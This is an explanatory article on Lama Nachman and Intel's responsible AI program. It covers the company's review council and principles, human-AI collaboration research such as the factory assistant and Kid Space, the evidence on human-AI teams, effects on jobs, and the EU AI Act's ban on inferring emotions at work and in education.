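# Lama Nachman on responsible AI and human-centered design at Intel

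## Nachman's role and Intel's review of AI projects

Lama Nachman is a computer engineer who joined the American chipmaker Intel in 2003 and went on to direct its Intelligent Systems Research Lab and lead its responsible AI program. Responsible AI is the practice of finding and reducing an AI system's potential harms to people, from its conception to its use. Since about 2020, Nachman has argued in talks, podcasts and opinion pieces that engineers should build AI to work with people and extend their abilities, and should look for its harms before they build it.

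Nachman practices a form of human-centered design, which starts from the observed needs of users and other people a system affects, and repeatedly tests prototypes with them. Intel's internal Responsible AI Advisory Council, which she headed, reviews the company's AI projects for potential harms. Her accounts of how the council works therefore describe her own program, and there is very little outside evidence to check them against.

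### From sensor networks to responsible AI

Nachman described her career on Cyber Security Inside, an Intel podcast. She started at the company working on wireless sensor networks, sets of small devices that take physical measurements and send them by radio. Her group then used sensors to monitor people, first for health purposes such as tracking prediabetes, later with wearables, and eventually with equipment that covered a whole room. This is context-aware computing, which uses cameras, microphones, wearables or radio signals to infer what people are doing. She wanted computers to help with tasks people do away from a screen, such as servicing a machine in a chip factory.

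From 2012 she also led the team that built communication software and sensors for the physicist Stephen Hawking, according to *Lama Nachman*, a biography from the HR Policy Association. She later championed the software's release as open source.

The lab she came to run combined several older Intel labs and put social scientists and designers alongside AI, hardware and software engineers. The social scientists study what people need, and the engineers work out what AI would have to do to meet those needs. Nachman told the podcast that this mix brings up ethical questions much earlier in a project. That seems plausible, because a researcher who has interviewed elderly people at home will have heard that they don't want a camera there, while an engineer might find out only after building one in.

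Nachman's colleague Chloe Autio, then in Intel's public policy group, explained on Cyber Security Inside's *What that Means* why Intel settled on the word "responsible". She preferred it to "ethics" because people disagree about whose ethics to apply. To her, it meant that everyone who makes or uses a system, not only data scientists, shares the job of thinking about its harms. She was also wary of the slogan "do no harm" because any new technology will have some bad consequences, and the work is to reduce them. Her views fit the review Nachman describes, which aims to find and reduce risks.

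### The record of her statements

Intel hosted or published half of the talks, interviews and articles that matter most here:

- **2021:** a talk at EmTech Next, a conference run by MIT Technology Review. The speaker page, MIT Technology Review's *Lama Nachman*, gives her title as director of the Human & AI Systems Research Lab.
- **About 2021:** the Cyber Security Inside interview, hosted by Intel. The episode has no date, but Nachman puts her arrival in 2003 "about 18 years ago".
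- **Probably about 2021:** an interview on Pondering AI, a podcast hosted by Kimberly Nevala of the software company SAS. It too has no date. Nevala introduces Nachman with nearly the same lab title as the EmTech page.
- **12 September 2022:** an op-ed, *Responsibly Harnessing the Power of AI*, published by Intel.
- **2 April 2024:** a second op-ed, *How Intel is Refining Its Approach to Responsible AI*, also published by Intel.
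- **Probably late 2024:** an interview with Digit, an Indian technology publication.

Nachman signed both op-eds, but Intel issued them as press releases, and the "we" in them is the company. They are better evidence of Intel's official position than of what Nachman would say on her own. She speaks more freely and more specifically in the podcasts.

### How a project goes through review

Intel launched its responsible AI program in 2017. Nachman writes in the second op-ed that researchers were still developing methods for dealing with bias at the time. The Advisory Council has members from several disciplines and reviews projects throughout their life cycles.

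On the Intel podcast, Nachman divided ethical concerns into two kinds. Some are about what a system does and whether anyone should build it, and her teams try to identify these before development starts. Others come from how engineers build it. For example, a camera and a Wi-Fi sensor can both detect that someone has walked into the kitchen, but the camera records much more. Nobody can settle concerns of this second kind until there is a design to look at, which is a good reason for a council to review a project more than once.

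The council's instrument is an ethical impact assessment. In 2022, by Nachman's account, it covered six areas. Intel (2023) set out what the company expects under each in a statement of its principles:

- *Human rights.* A project should respect the rights of everyone it affects, in line with United Nations and OECD guidelines for business.
- *Human oversight.* Users and other interested parties should be able to assess what a system produces and intervene when they need to.
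- *Explainable use of AI.* Developers should give information on recommended uses, potential harms, training data and the results of bias tests.
- *Security, safety and reliability.* Products should resist tampering, and Intel tries to limit them to their intended use.
- *Personal privacy.* Intel should be open about why it needs personal data, and give people choice and control.
- *Equity and inclusion.* Teams should look for bias in the data, in the model and in its uses, including the unintended ones.

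These headings are sensible but loosely worded. Developers "should strive to" provide information, and Intel "strives to" limit its products to their intended use. This wording gives a reviewer something to ask about but no pass mark, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same project complied.

Mitigation follows the assessment as early as possible. Council members also train development teams and give them feedback and support. In its 2021-22 report, Intel described a developer workshop it ran with Article One, a human rights consultancy, and noted "increased participation in this process across all business units". Since participation had room to increase, the review probably did not cover everything Intel was building at that time.

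Nachman does not explain in either op-ed what a team has to submit, what finding would send a project to the full council, or whether the council can order a change or stop a project. Intel's statement of principles omits the same details. Nachman does write that the council's training and feedback are there to ensure "consistency and compliance", which hints at some authority. Intel specifies no penalty for its own projects, only for outsiders. On its program page, *Responsible AI*, the company says it will act when it learns that someone is using its products to violate human rights, up to restricting or ending its business with the partner concerned.

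This gap matters because a council that can block a product has leverage over every team that wants to ship one, whereas an advisory council's influence depends on how willing each team is to listen and how close the deadline is.

### What changed by 2024

The spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, changed the program in a few ways. One was the addition of a seventh principle, "protect the environment". Intel adopted it in late 2023, according to its 2024-25 corporate responsibility report, and Nachman presented it in the April 2024 op-ed as a response to growing concern about AI's environmental impact. Under this principle, Intel is to consider energy efficiency and carbon emissions throughout a system's life, and to develop hardware and software that improve efficiency and reduce emissions.

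This principle is easy for Intel to adopt because it already wants to sell efficient chips. Intel wrote guidance on the principle for development teams in 2024, but its other examples of the principle in practice are mostly its own technology, such as a tool that adjusts a processor's power settings to the load.

The program also began to address AI that Intel's staff use. By April 2024 it had guidance on deploying large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, more safely within the company. Nachman's colleagues were also developing a taxonomy of the ways generative AI can mislead people in real situations.

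Intel then relied more on written guidance. In 2024, facing what Intel called "unprecedented growth in AI projects", its social scientists compiled a library of guidance documents and issue briefs on the most common risks. Intel's corporate responsibility report for 2025-26 describes further additions, including a brief on the risks of public repositories from which developers download open-source models. For more complex projects, specialists work through the risks with the team.

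Intel now seems to use documents for the common risks and have people review the hard cases, though it doesn't describe these as two tracks. Some such arrangement was probably unavoidable, because a council cannot study every project in a company where everyone has started using AI. The weak point is identifying the hard cases, and Intel does not explain who does that or how.

The name of one principle has also changed. In April 2024 Nachman listed it as "promote equity and inclusion", and Intel's web page *Responsible AI Principles* uses the same words. Intel's last two annual reports use only "promote inclusion". The document version of the principles also uses the shorter name, and it replaces the "diverse backgrounds" of developers with "wide-ranging backgrounds". Both versions include the same commitment to look for bias in datasets and models.

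### Data-labeling workers and the RESUMAIS center

In the second op-ed, Nachman discussed the workers around the world who label, clean, annotate or check the data that AI models learn from. The industry calls this data enrichment, and a review of products could easily miss the people who do it. Nachman wrote that her program was working with Intel's supply chain staff on these workers' human rights, drawing on the company's two decades of experience with forced labor issues and responsible sourcing.

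A company that buys labeled data is in much the same position as one that buys minerals, because the worst conditions may be several contractors away and the buyer has to look for them. In 2024, Intel initiated and helped lead a pilot with the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group concerned with supply chains. The pilot's stated purpose was to address the exploitation of vulnerable data workers. Intel listed it among its highlights for that year, but the responsible AI pages of the next report don't mention the pilot or give any results. It may have ended or moved to another part of the company.

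The op-ed also announced the Intel Center of Excellence on Responsible Human-AI Systems (RESUMAIS), a multiyear research effort with four European institutions: ELLIS Alicante in Spain, and in Germany the research center DFKI, the FZI Research Center for Information Technology and Leibniz Universität Hannover. Its subjects include fairness, accountability, transparency and collaboration between people and AI.

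It is unclear whether RESUMAIS is still active. Intel lists it on the program page, but that page may be out of date, because it still lists the US AI Safety Institute Consortium under its old name, which Intel had stopped using by its 2025-26 report. Intel does not mention the center in the responsible AI pages of its last two annual reports.

### No count of projects reviewed, changed or stopped

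The simplest way to judge a review council is by how many projects it has reviewed, how many it has changed, and whether it has stopped any. Intel's corporate responsibility reports are the natural place for this information, but the responsible AI pages of the 2024-25 and 2025-26 reports include none of it. Intel reports that its AI projects have increased and its methods have improved, but it doesn't quantify the growth or measure what the better methods achieved.

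Intel gives no figures on the AI council's reviews, and not even one anonymous example of a project that changed during review. It is more specific elsewhere in the 2025-26 report, where it records that government officials made 163 visits to its sites in 2025, 61 of them about health and safety, and that it received no significant fines.

Outsiders therefore cannot judge the council's effect. These reports could have come from a council that had rejected a dozen bad ideas or from one that had approved everything. Intel may have decent reasons not to name projects, since unreleased products are confidential and a team might be less frank if it expected to appear in a report, but those reasons don't explain why it hasn't published the number of projects rejected. Until it does, Nachman's description of the review as "rigorous" in both op-eds is only the company's own assessment.

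### The program and Nachman's post in 2026

The program still exists. In the 2025-26 report, Intel describes an Advisory Council that weighs risks against the seven principles. The company says it is updating the process to comply with new rules such as the European Union's AI Act. The strategy's three pillars are now governance, research and products. A year earlier, it had a fourth, "inclusive AI."

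The most concrete item for 2025 is an internal software library that Intel built to test the safety of the fine-tuned models it releases (existing models that it has trained further for a particular use). The library extends a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons so that Intel can run the tests locally before releasing a model. These tests are narrower than an ethical impact assessment, but they produce results that someone else could check.

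Intel's workforce fell from 109,000 at the end of 2024 to 85,100 a year later, according to its *2025-26 Corporate Responsibility Report Data File* (2026). Intel does not report how many employees work on responsible AI, so the effect of the cuts on the program is unknown.

An undated HR Policy Association biography describes Nachman as an Intel Senior Fellow, director of the Intelligent Systems Research Lab, and head of both the responsible AI program and the council. It lists 26 years of expertise, three more than the 2021 conference page, which suggests it was written in about 2024. It is also unclear whether she still holds any of those posts at the end of 2026.

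In September 2026 Intel closed an AI research lab in Israel and laid off its 13 employees, as Globes reported in *Intel shuts down Israel AI lab* (2026). The lab, headed by Moshe Waserblatt, worked on AI agents and on making models run faster. It was separate from Nachman's group, and its closure doesn't indicate what happened to hers.

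## How people and AI are meant to work together

Nachman thinks companies tend to take the wrong approach to adopting AI. She said on Pondering AI that manufacturers usually look for a subtask that is repetitive, predictable and rich in data, and train a system to do it instead of a person. The number of such subtasks is limited, because a system has to be retrained whenever the work changes. She would rather look at the whole job, find where people make mistakes or lose time, and build AI to address those problems. The person and the AI are then treated as one unit, a human-AI system, and judged by what they produce together.

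Intel promoted the same idea in its 2021 EmTech session. MIT Technology Review's *Amplifying Human Potential* (2021) describes it as a move from "human / AI competition to human / AI collaboration". That slogan could be used for almost any product, so the details of Nachman's method matter more.

### From field research to testing with users

Her lab starts with ethnography, in which researchers observe and interview people where they live or work. When it studied early education, parents said they worried about screen time but also feared that their children would fall behind without technology. The lab therefore designed for children playing with blocks on a rug, whereas a team that started from the technology would probably have built a tablet app.

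Before building any AI, the lab may run a "Wizard of Oz" trial, in which a person plays the part of the AI. The designers learn whether a perfect version of the system would meet the need. If it wouldn't, they can drop the idea early. A good result is less conclusive, because the real system will make different mistakes from a person's.

The lab then builds prototypes, rough at first and later closer to the finished system. It tries them with everyone they affect, including teachers, students and parents in a school, or a disabled user and the carers whose routine changes when the equipment does.

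The work with Stephen Hawking shows how long this can take. Hawking controlled his computer with one small muscle in his cheek, the equivalent of pressing a single button. When Nachman's team met him, he could write about one word a minute, according to a blog post by Edward Dixon, a data scientist at Intel. The team added software that predicted his next words. They had him try the system repeatedly as they added features, and sometimes they started over. Nachman jokes that Hawking was both a designer and a debugger on the project, and says she wondered several times whether the problem could be solved.

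### Asking a person when the AI is unsure

Nachman said on Pondering AI, "If we wait for AI to be perfect, we will never deploy AI." She wants designers to plan for errors by using uncertainty estimation, which estimates how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. When that likelihood is high, the system prompts a person for input. This is one way of keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person can check, correct or decide while the system is running.

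Nachman expects people and AI to do much better together than either would alone because they are good at different things. AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data, while people can learn from a few examples in ambiguous situations they have never seen before.

An invented example shows what this could be worth. Suppose an AI system and a technician each diagnose 90% of machine faults correctly. The system keeps the 80% of cases it is surest of and gets 97% of them right. The technician decides the remaining 20% and gets 90% of those right. The accuracy of the pair is then:

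0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 90% = 95.6%

Errors fall by more than half, though neither the person nor the system has become more accurate. The whole gain comes from the system's confidence scores. If the scores don't indicate which cases the system is likely to get right, the cases it keeps are no easier than the others, so it gets 90% of them right and the pair's accuracy stays at 90%.

The example also assumes that the technician does better than the system on the cases it hands over. For the system to average 90% overall, it must be right on only 62% of those cases. They might be hard for everyone, and if the technician also got 62% of them right, the pair would be back at 90%. The arrangement improves accuracy only if people and AI find different things difficult, so it depends on Nachman's claim that they have different strengths.

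### The chip-factory assistant

The lab could try this in Intel's factories. Chip making is heavily automated, but Nachman pointed out on Cyber Security Inside that the factories are still full of people, who repair machines and switch them from one product to another.

The assistant reads the written specifications for a procedure and works out the steps. It then follows the technician through a camera and matches each action to a step. If the technician forgets something or needs information from the specifications, the assistant can supply it. It can also pass on what it has recorded from other technicians, so that a novice benefits from an expert's experience. When the assistant misidentifies an action, the technician tells it what the action was, and it learns from the correction.

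Elizabeth Anne Watkins, a social scientist in Nachman's lab, described the project, called MARIE (Multimodal Activity Recognition in Industrial Environments), on a podcast from MIT Sloan Management Review. Developers normally collect labeled data before they deploy a system, but Intel deploys MARIE early and has technicians supply the labels by saying aloud what they are doing. This gets around a shortage of data but gives the technicians extra work. Some of them get annoyed when the system interrupts a delicate job to ask what they are doing and guesses wrong.

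Their complaint points to a burden that the invented example leaves out. The technician in the example handles one case in five, but a newly installed system may be unsure about most cases. Nachman raised the objection herself, asking whether she had just moved the pain from developers to users. She answered that the system also learns from manuals and from watching, with only rough labels, and can take on more as it improves. Her answer is plausible, but Watkins described the project as "still deep in development", so it is better evidence of what the lab intends than of what works.

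A system that keeps learning can also get worse. Nachman mentioned chatbots that pick up racism, and said developers need to work out in advance what could go wrong and how they would notice it. She relies on the person working with the AI to catch such errors as they happen.

### Agency and the speech aid

For a user who can barely move, composing a reply takes so long that the silence disrupts the conversation. In their work for the roboticist Peter Scott-Morgan, Nachman's team therefore went beyond predicting words and offered him whole replies to choose from. They hoped a later version would listen to the conversation and tailor its suggestions to the user.

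Suppose a friend asks about the weekend, and the system suggests "It was great, thanks." The user had a dull weekend and would have liked to joke about it, but picks the suggestion because it is quick. The system records this as a success and offers similar replies next time. Dixon compares the system to a host who mistakes a guest's politeness for enthusiasm and serves the same unwanted treat at every visit.

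Nachman worries about agency, a person's ability to decide and express what they intend rather than settle for what a system offers. Most people sometimes accept a suggestion that is close enough, but they can easily type something else when it matters. Someone who writes with one muscle is much more tempted to accept such suggestions, and over the years the system could narrow what they say.

Uncertainty estimation doesn't solve this problem, because the system treats each hurried choice as approval. Its confidence in the wrong reply rises, so it becomes less likely to request the user's input.

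Her remedy is to let the user flag a poor choice in the moment, perhaps by looking at a mark on the screen. Later, when no one is waiting for a reply, the system replays the exchange and the user gives the response they would have preferred. The system then treats that correction as strong evidence when it retrains.

The idea is neat because it separates what the user accepted from what they meant, which an ordinary record of selections can't do. It would still be a lot of work for someone who finds every letter an effort, and the system would have to record conversations. Nachman said her lab was still researching it, so whether users would keep it up is an open question.

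### Experiments on human-AI teams

Nachman makes two claims about human-AI systems. The weaker claim is that AI helps people do better than they would alone, and she says there is no point in deploying it if it doesn't. The stronger claim is that a person and an AI working together outperform either one working alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested both claims in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured effect size with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the pair did better.

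| Comparison | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better partner, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Pair against the better partner, making decisions | −0.27 |
| Pair against the better partner, creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Pair against the better partner, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better partner, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

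The evidence here suggests that AI improves people's work, but that people and AI together do not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The 2026 review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a similar pattern in healthcare, where AI often improves clinicians' work but the pair rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

How well people and AI perform together depends a lot on which is better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, AI classified 73% of bird images correctly and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, AI scored 73% and people 55%, but together they reached only 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

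Nachman had made a similar point in April 2024, on Masters of Scale's *How AI adds to human potential*. She said that experts know what to ignore in an AI system's output, and that people without that expertise are more vulnerable to its mistakes. She was probably right, but this is a difficulty for the factory assistant, which is supposed to help novices most.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference. This is limited evidence against uncertainty estimation, because the experiments mostly tested a different arrangement from the one in the worked example. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, so that arrangement is still largely untested. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence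 interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or hurts.

The analysis also left out tasks that either a person or an AI system can't do alone. Hawking's speech aid is an example, since no AI could have known what he wanted to say. These averages are therefore not evidence against the speech aid, which is Nachman's best case for collaboration.

The experiments may also have understated people's abilities. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same 74 papers. A typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never told them the right answers. Pairs tended to beat the better partner, by 0.30, when participants saw both explanations of the AI's output and the right answers, although the interval included zero.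 Pairs did worse than the better partner, by 0.31, when participants saw explanations but not the right answers.

None of the studies varied this feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. But the result makes sense, and it is encouraging for workplaces, where people use the same system for months and often find out when it was wrong. It also adds to Nachman's account of the factory assistant, which is mostly about how the AI learns, because the technician also has to learn when to believe the AI.

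Some newer evidence suggests that AI can choose sensible moments to involve a person. In *Who Takes the Lead*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model and a person each steer a figure through a shared maze. At every turn, the model either moved its own figure or gave the move to the person. The three capable models gave away the first move about 80% of the time when the person had the shorter route, and almost never otherwise. A weaker model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, did not make this distinction.

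This is a limited test of Nachman's idea. The models could work out who was closer from a full map, which is much easier than recognizing that an answer is wrong. The human players were also four of the paper's authors.

### Long tasks and when AI "takes over"

Pairs did worst in the experiments where the AI was the stronger partner, so Nachman's argument depends partly on how fast AI improves. At the April 2024 event, Alexandr Wang, co-founder of Scale AI, said that models usually went wrong by the third, fourth or fifth step of a problem, and that people would always have the advantage in long reasoning. Asked whether she agreed that this would take AI a long time, Nachman said, "There is no question that that's where AI struggles," but she made no forecast. She advised young people to learn critical thinking and reasoning, since they couldn't trust what AI generates.

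That was a fair description of the models of the time, but it is badly out of date. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In METR's original results, the horizon doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer. It found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Doubling every four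 months from April 2024 to November 2026 would multiply the horizon by about 200.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is small compared with a 200-fold increase.

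Her advice about critical thinking has held up better. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the gap is closing. On evaluation design, newer models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

Nachman said on Pondering AI that if a system keeps learning after deployment, perhaps the question is "when does it take over" rather than when to deploy it. In context, she seems to have meant that the system would gradually take on more parts of a task, but the remark is in tension with her opposition to replacing people and her belief that AI will never be perfect. She is willing to hand over control in some cases. She told the 2024 audience that she happily rides in the back of a driverless Waymo,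 but that her Tesla's self-driving drove her crazy because she was behind the wheel and wanted to decide when to change lanes.

Still, a technician who corrects the assistant makes it less dependent on technicians, at least for the knowledge part of the job. Watkins is firmer than Nachman on this point. She says of the delicate manual work, "A computer cannot do that," and expects it to be many years before computers can handle the problems that come up. Her argument supports a lasting need for technicians' manual skill more than for their judgment.

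The argument that people should stay in the loop because they improve the results gets weaker as AI gets better. Nachman's argument about agency is less affected by this, because only the user of a speech aid can say whether a reply was what they meant, however good the aid becomes. That argument is harder to make for a technician diagnosing a fault, where there is a right answer and the AI might be more likely to find it.

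### Jobs

Nachman expected AI to eliminate many jobs, even if it was designed to help people. Jeff Berman, the host of the 2024 event, described a small law firm that needed fewer paralegals because of AI, and asked why other companies wouldn't cut costs the same way. "They can, and that will happen," she replied. She said she would be shocked if there were no dip in some fields. But she rejected the assumption that the amount of work is fixed, and thought AI could lead to kinds of work nobody has imagined yet. She also hoped AI could teach displaced workers new skills quickly, which earlier automation couldn't do.

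The best evidence so far fits parts of this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and found no widespread job losses from AI through June 2026. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

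The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Nachman has drawn this distinction since at least 2021, and its appearance in payroll data is a point in her favor. But the data don't prove that better design would have saved the jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller effect.

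Her hope for retraining looks less well founded. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals. An AI tutor can help a technician learn a new procedure, but it does little for a graduate whom nobody hires as one.

The factory assistant may add to the difficulty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge picked up through practice. The assistant learns from experts who say aloud what they know from practice. That could help novices catch up with the experts, or it could reduce the company's need for both.

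## Privacy, bias and misuse in systems that observe people

The technology Nachman builds has to observe people to help them. Her teams have used cameras, microphones and measurements of heart rate, skin conductance and brain signals to work out what people are doing and sometimes how they feel. She told Pondering AI that much of this data is very private, and that she worries about privacy, agency, misuse, bias and unequal access.

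Nachman's lab studied how AI could restore some of the cues that remote colleagues miss in video meetings. But she pointed out that people at a screen easily forget about the person on the other end and may show feelings they would hide face to face. A system that picks up those feelings might improve the conversation, or it might be "spying on you", as she put it.

### Collecting less data

Nachman described her lab's privacy rules on Cyber Security Inside. Her teams ask how little data a project could work with. They process that data as close to the sensor as they can, so that raw recordings don't go to a server. They also try to narrow the gap between what a system senses and what it infers.

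The last rule favors the Wi-Fi sensor over the camera in Nachman's example of someone walking into the kitchen. A video also shows anyone who obtains it what the person was wearing and who else was there, while a sensor that registers only movement collects much less information that could leak.

The older people Nachman's lab interviewed at home were willing to let a system check that they were managing their daily routine, because it could help them live at home for longer. But they refused cameras because they worried about someone seeing them.

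### Sensing people through Wi-Fi

The lab's alternative was Wi-Fi. A person who walks through a room disturbs the radio signals in it, and engineers normally treat that disturbance as noise. Nachman's team trains machine-learning models to match patterns of disturbance to activities. Movement is the simplest thing to detect, but a system can also recognize that someone is walking toward a PC and start waking it up. Nachman expected that it would eventually recognize someone making dinner.

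The lab also had prototypes that detected breathing from chest movement. This movement is much smaller than a step, but it repeats at a regular rate, which makes it easier to distinguish from random interference.

For the older people in her research, Wi-Fi probably protects privacy because it produces no images of them. But how much can be inferred from the signal depends on the model. A signal that shows someone is in the kitchen may also contain their breathing, which a better model could extract later. Nachman described a roadmap in which more becomes detectable as signals and computing improve. If a company stores the raw signal, a resident who agreed to kitchen monitoring may also have handed over a record of how they sleep. The system therefore has to discard the signal once it has produced its result.

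Wi-Fi sensing is also harder to notice than a camera. People recognize a camera and can cover it or leave the room. A router looks the same whether or not it is sensing, and its signal passes through walls, so it might detect a visitor or neighbor who never agreed to be monitored. Wi-Fi sensing is a better choice than a camera for a resident who wants it and can switch it off, but it is worse for people who don't know it is there.

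### Why she wants regulation

Companies also want personal data to train their models. Federated learning, which Nachman cited in her 2022 op-ed, is one way to partly protect this data. Each hospital or device trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server that combines them. The raw data stays where it is, although the changes can still reveal some information about it.

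By 2024 Nachman doubted that the industry would fix its privacy problem by itself. Asked at the Masters of Scale event whether people should be scared about privacy, she said, "We should absolutely be scared." The use of people's data for training, she said, "can only be solved by regulation". She thought that companies could build systems that keep data private, but that they wanted the data to advance AI. Competition might lead some to offer privacy as a selling point, she thought, but governments would still have to make sure they kept their promises. This is a good argument, because customers can't see what a company does with their data.

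Nachman also said that people should decide whether to give up their data. That choice is harder to offer with the systems her lab studies. Nobody asks a guest in a house with Wi-Fi sensing for permission to collect their data, and a six-year-old can't easily opt out of a system the whole class is using.

### Kid Space

The block-building research described earlier led to Kid Space, her lab's system for teaching math through play. *Data Augmentation with Paraphrase Generation and Entity Extraction for Multimodal Dialogue System* (2022) gives the age range as five to eight and describes a game in which large flowerpots stand for tens and small ones for ones. Nachman co-wrote papers on the project, including *Exploring Kid Space in the wild* by Aslan, Agrawal and colleagues (2022).

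The school version projects Oscar, an animated teddy bear, onto a wall, where he talks to the children as a fellow learner. Cameras (Nachman mentioned five) track the children's poses, gestures and toys. Overhead microphones pick up their voices, and a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser light, detects when a child touches the wall. The home version needs only a laptop, a depth camera and a mat with objects for counting. Nachman wanted the system to show teachers where a child was struggling, confused or excited.

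In *Kid Space*, her colleagues Aslan and Durham reported on trials between 2020 and 2022. Fourteen first-graders in Hillsboro, Oregon, scored higher on a math test after the sessions than before, and all 14 wanted to play with Oscar again. Twelve second-graders tried the home version in "Wizard of Oz" sessions. They were physically active about 90% of the time and looked at the screen for as little as half the time. Their parents worried less about screen time than with ordinary computer games.

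These are good signs for a prototype but weak evidence that it teaches math. The researchers mention no comparison group, and children may do better on a second test because they have seen the first.

The figures on emotion are even less certain. Aslan and Durham reported that children at home were satisfied about 80% of the time and excited about 20%. A June 2025 post by Aslan, Alyuz and Sharma, *Intel Labs’ Kid Space Conversational AI Facilitates Collaborative Problem-Solving Among Students*, put the figures at nearly 94% and about 5% without explaining the change. The difference could come from extra sessions, but if the labeling changed, how excited a child seems depends heavily on who is judging.

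The 2025 post also describes the final study, in which the system tracked the attention, interest and emotional state of children working in pairs. These measures correlated with how the children solved problems together. But their teachers said the 14 participants had strong social skills and high attention spans. Engagement is probably easiest to detect in children like these, and their teachers would probably have the least need for a system that detects it.

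Intel put the earlier trials through a privacy assessment and obtained signed consent. Nachman said that the home version processes its data locally. Local processing protects families who use a finished product, but researchers need recordings to develop one. Okur, Fuentes Alba and colleagues, including Nachman (2023), tested speech recognition on data from the children's sessions at home.

### Detecting raised hands and emotions

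Nachman told Pondering AI that people keep suggesting a system to detect which children are raising their hands, and that she wonders how it would end up being used. A teacher could use it to notice a child who never gets a turn, but a school could use it to grade participation. She also expected children to learn to get around such systems, which would make the systems "totally useless".

The human rights organization ARTICLE 19 found that students feigned interest to earn rewards from a classroom system made by Hanwang Education, a Chinese company, according to the Digital Futures Commission's *Education Data Futures* (2022). The system may have harmed their learning, since the effort they put into looking interested could have gone into the lesson.

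Intel's own research drew similar criticism. Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022) described a plan to test Intel's technology in Class, a virtual school program that runs on Zoom. Class already counted how often students raised their hands. Intel's technology used images of students' faces and information about what they were working on to judge whether they were bored, distracted or confused.

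Critics told Protocol that nobody can reliably read states such as boredom from a face, because expressions vary between cultures and individuals. Intel's method doesn't solve this problem. The researchers hired psychologists to label videos of students and kept an example only if at least two of three labelers agreed. Their agreement shows that a student looked bored to them, not that the student was bored. Discarding the disputed examples also removes hard cases that a teacher would still face.

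Sinem Aslan, who works in Nachman's lab, said the aim was to show teachers when students needed help, and that "we don't want this technology to be a surveillance system". Nandita Sampath of Consumer Reports replied that a school could use it to judge students, whatever Intel intended. Angela Dancey, a college instructor, feared administrators would use the scores against teachers too. Four days after publication, Intel added that the work was a research proof of concept and that the company had "no near-term plans to productize the technology".

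How a school uses the results matters because even a fairly good detector makes many mistakes. Suppose that three students in a class of 30 are confused, and that the detector flags 80% of confused students and 10% of the rest. On average, it will flag 2.4 confused students and 2.7 others. If a teacher walks over to check, each mistake wastes a minute, but if the school stores the flags, more than half of the flags on record will be wrong.

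Protocol did not quote Nachman, and she shouldn't be held to her colleagues' answers. But her case for Kid Space also depends on teachers using the information to help a child, and Sampath's objection applies to it too, because a school that has bought the system doesn't have to use it as Intel intended.

### The European ban

The European Union has since banned most of this. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guide *Prohibited practices* says the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The law's reasons are close to those of Protocol's critics, namely that emotion recognition is unreliable and that students and workers are in a weak position to object to it.

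The European Commission's non-binding guidelines list a system that infers students' interest and attention as an example of a prohibited practice, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). A European school almost certainly could not use the Intel tool planned for Class. Kid Space would have the same problem wherever it tracked children's emotional state, but not where it followed only their speech and flowerpots.

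The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes the limits of the ban:

- It covers emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces, voices and gestures. Inferring them from written text is allowed.
- Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may check whether a pilot is tired.
- The safety exception is for protecting life and health, and the medical exception doesn't extend to monitoring staff for stress or burnout.
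- The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as including distance learning and work from home.
- Emotion recognition outside work and education remains legal, but counts as high-risk.

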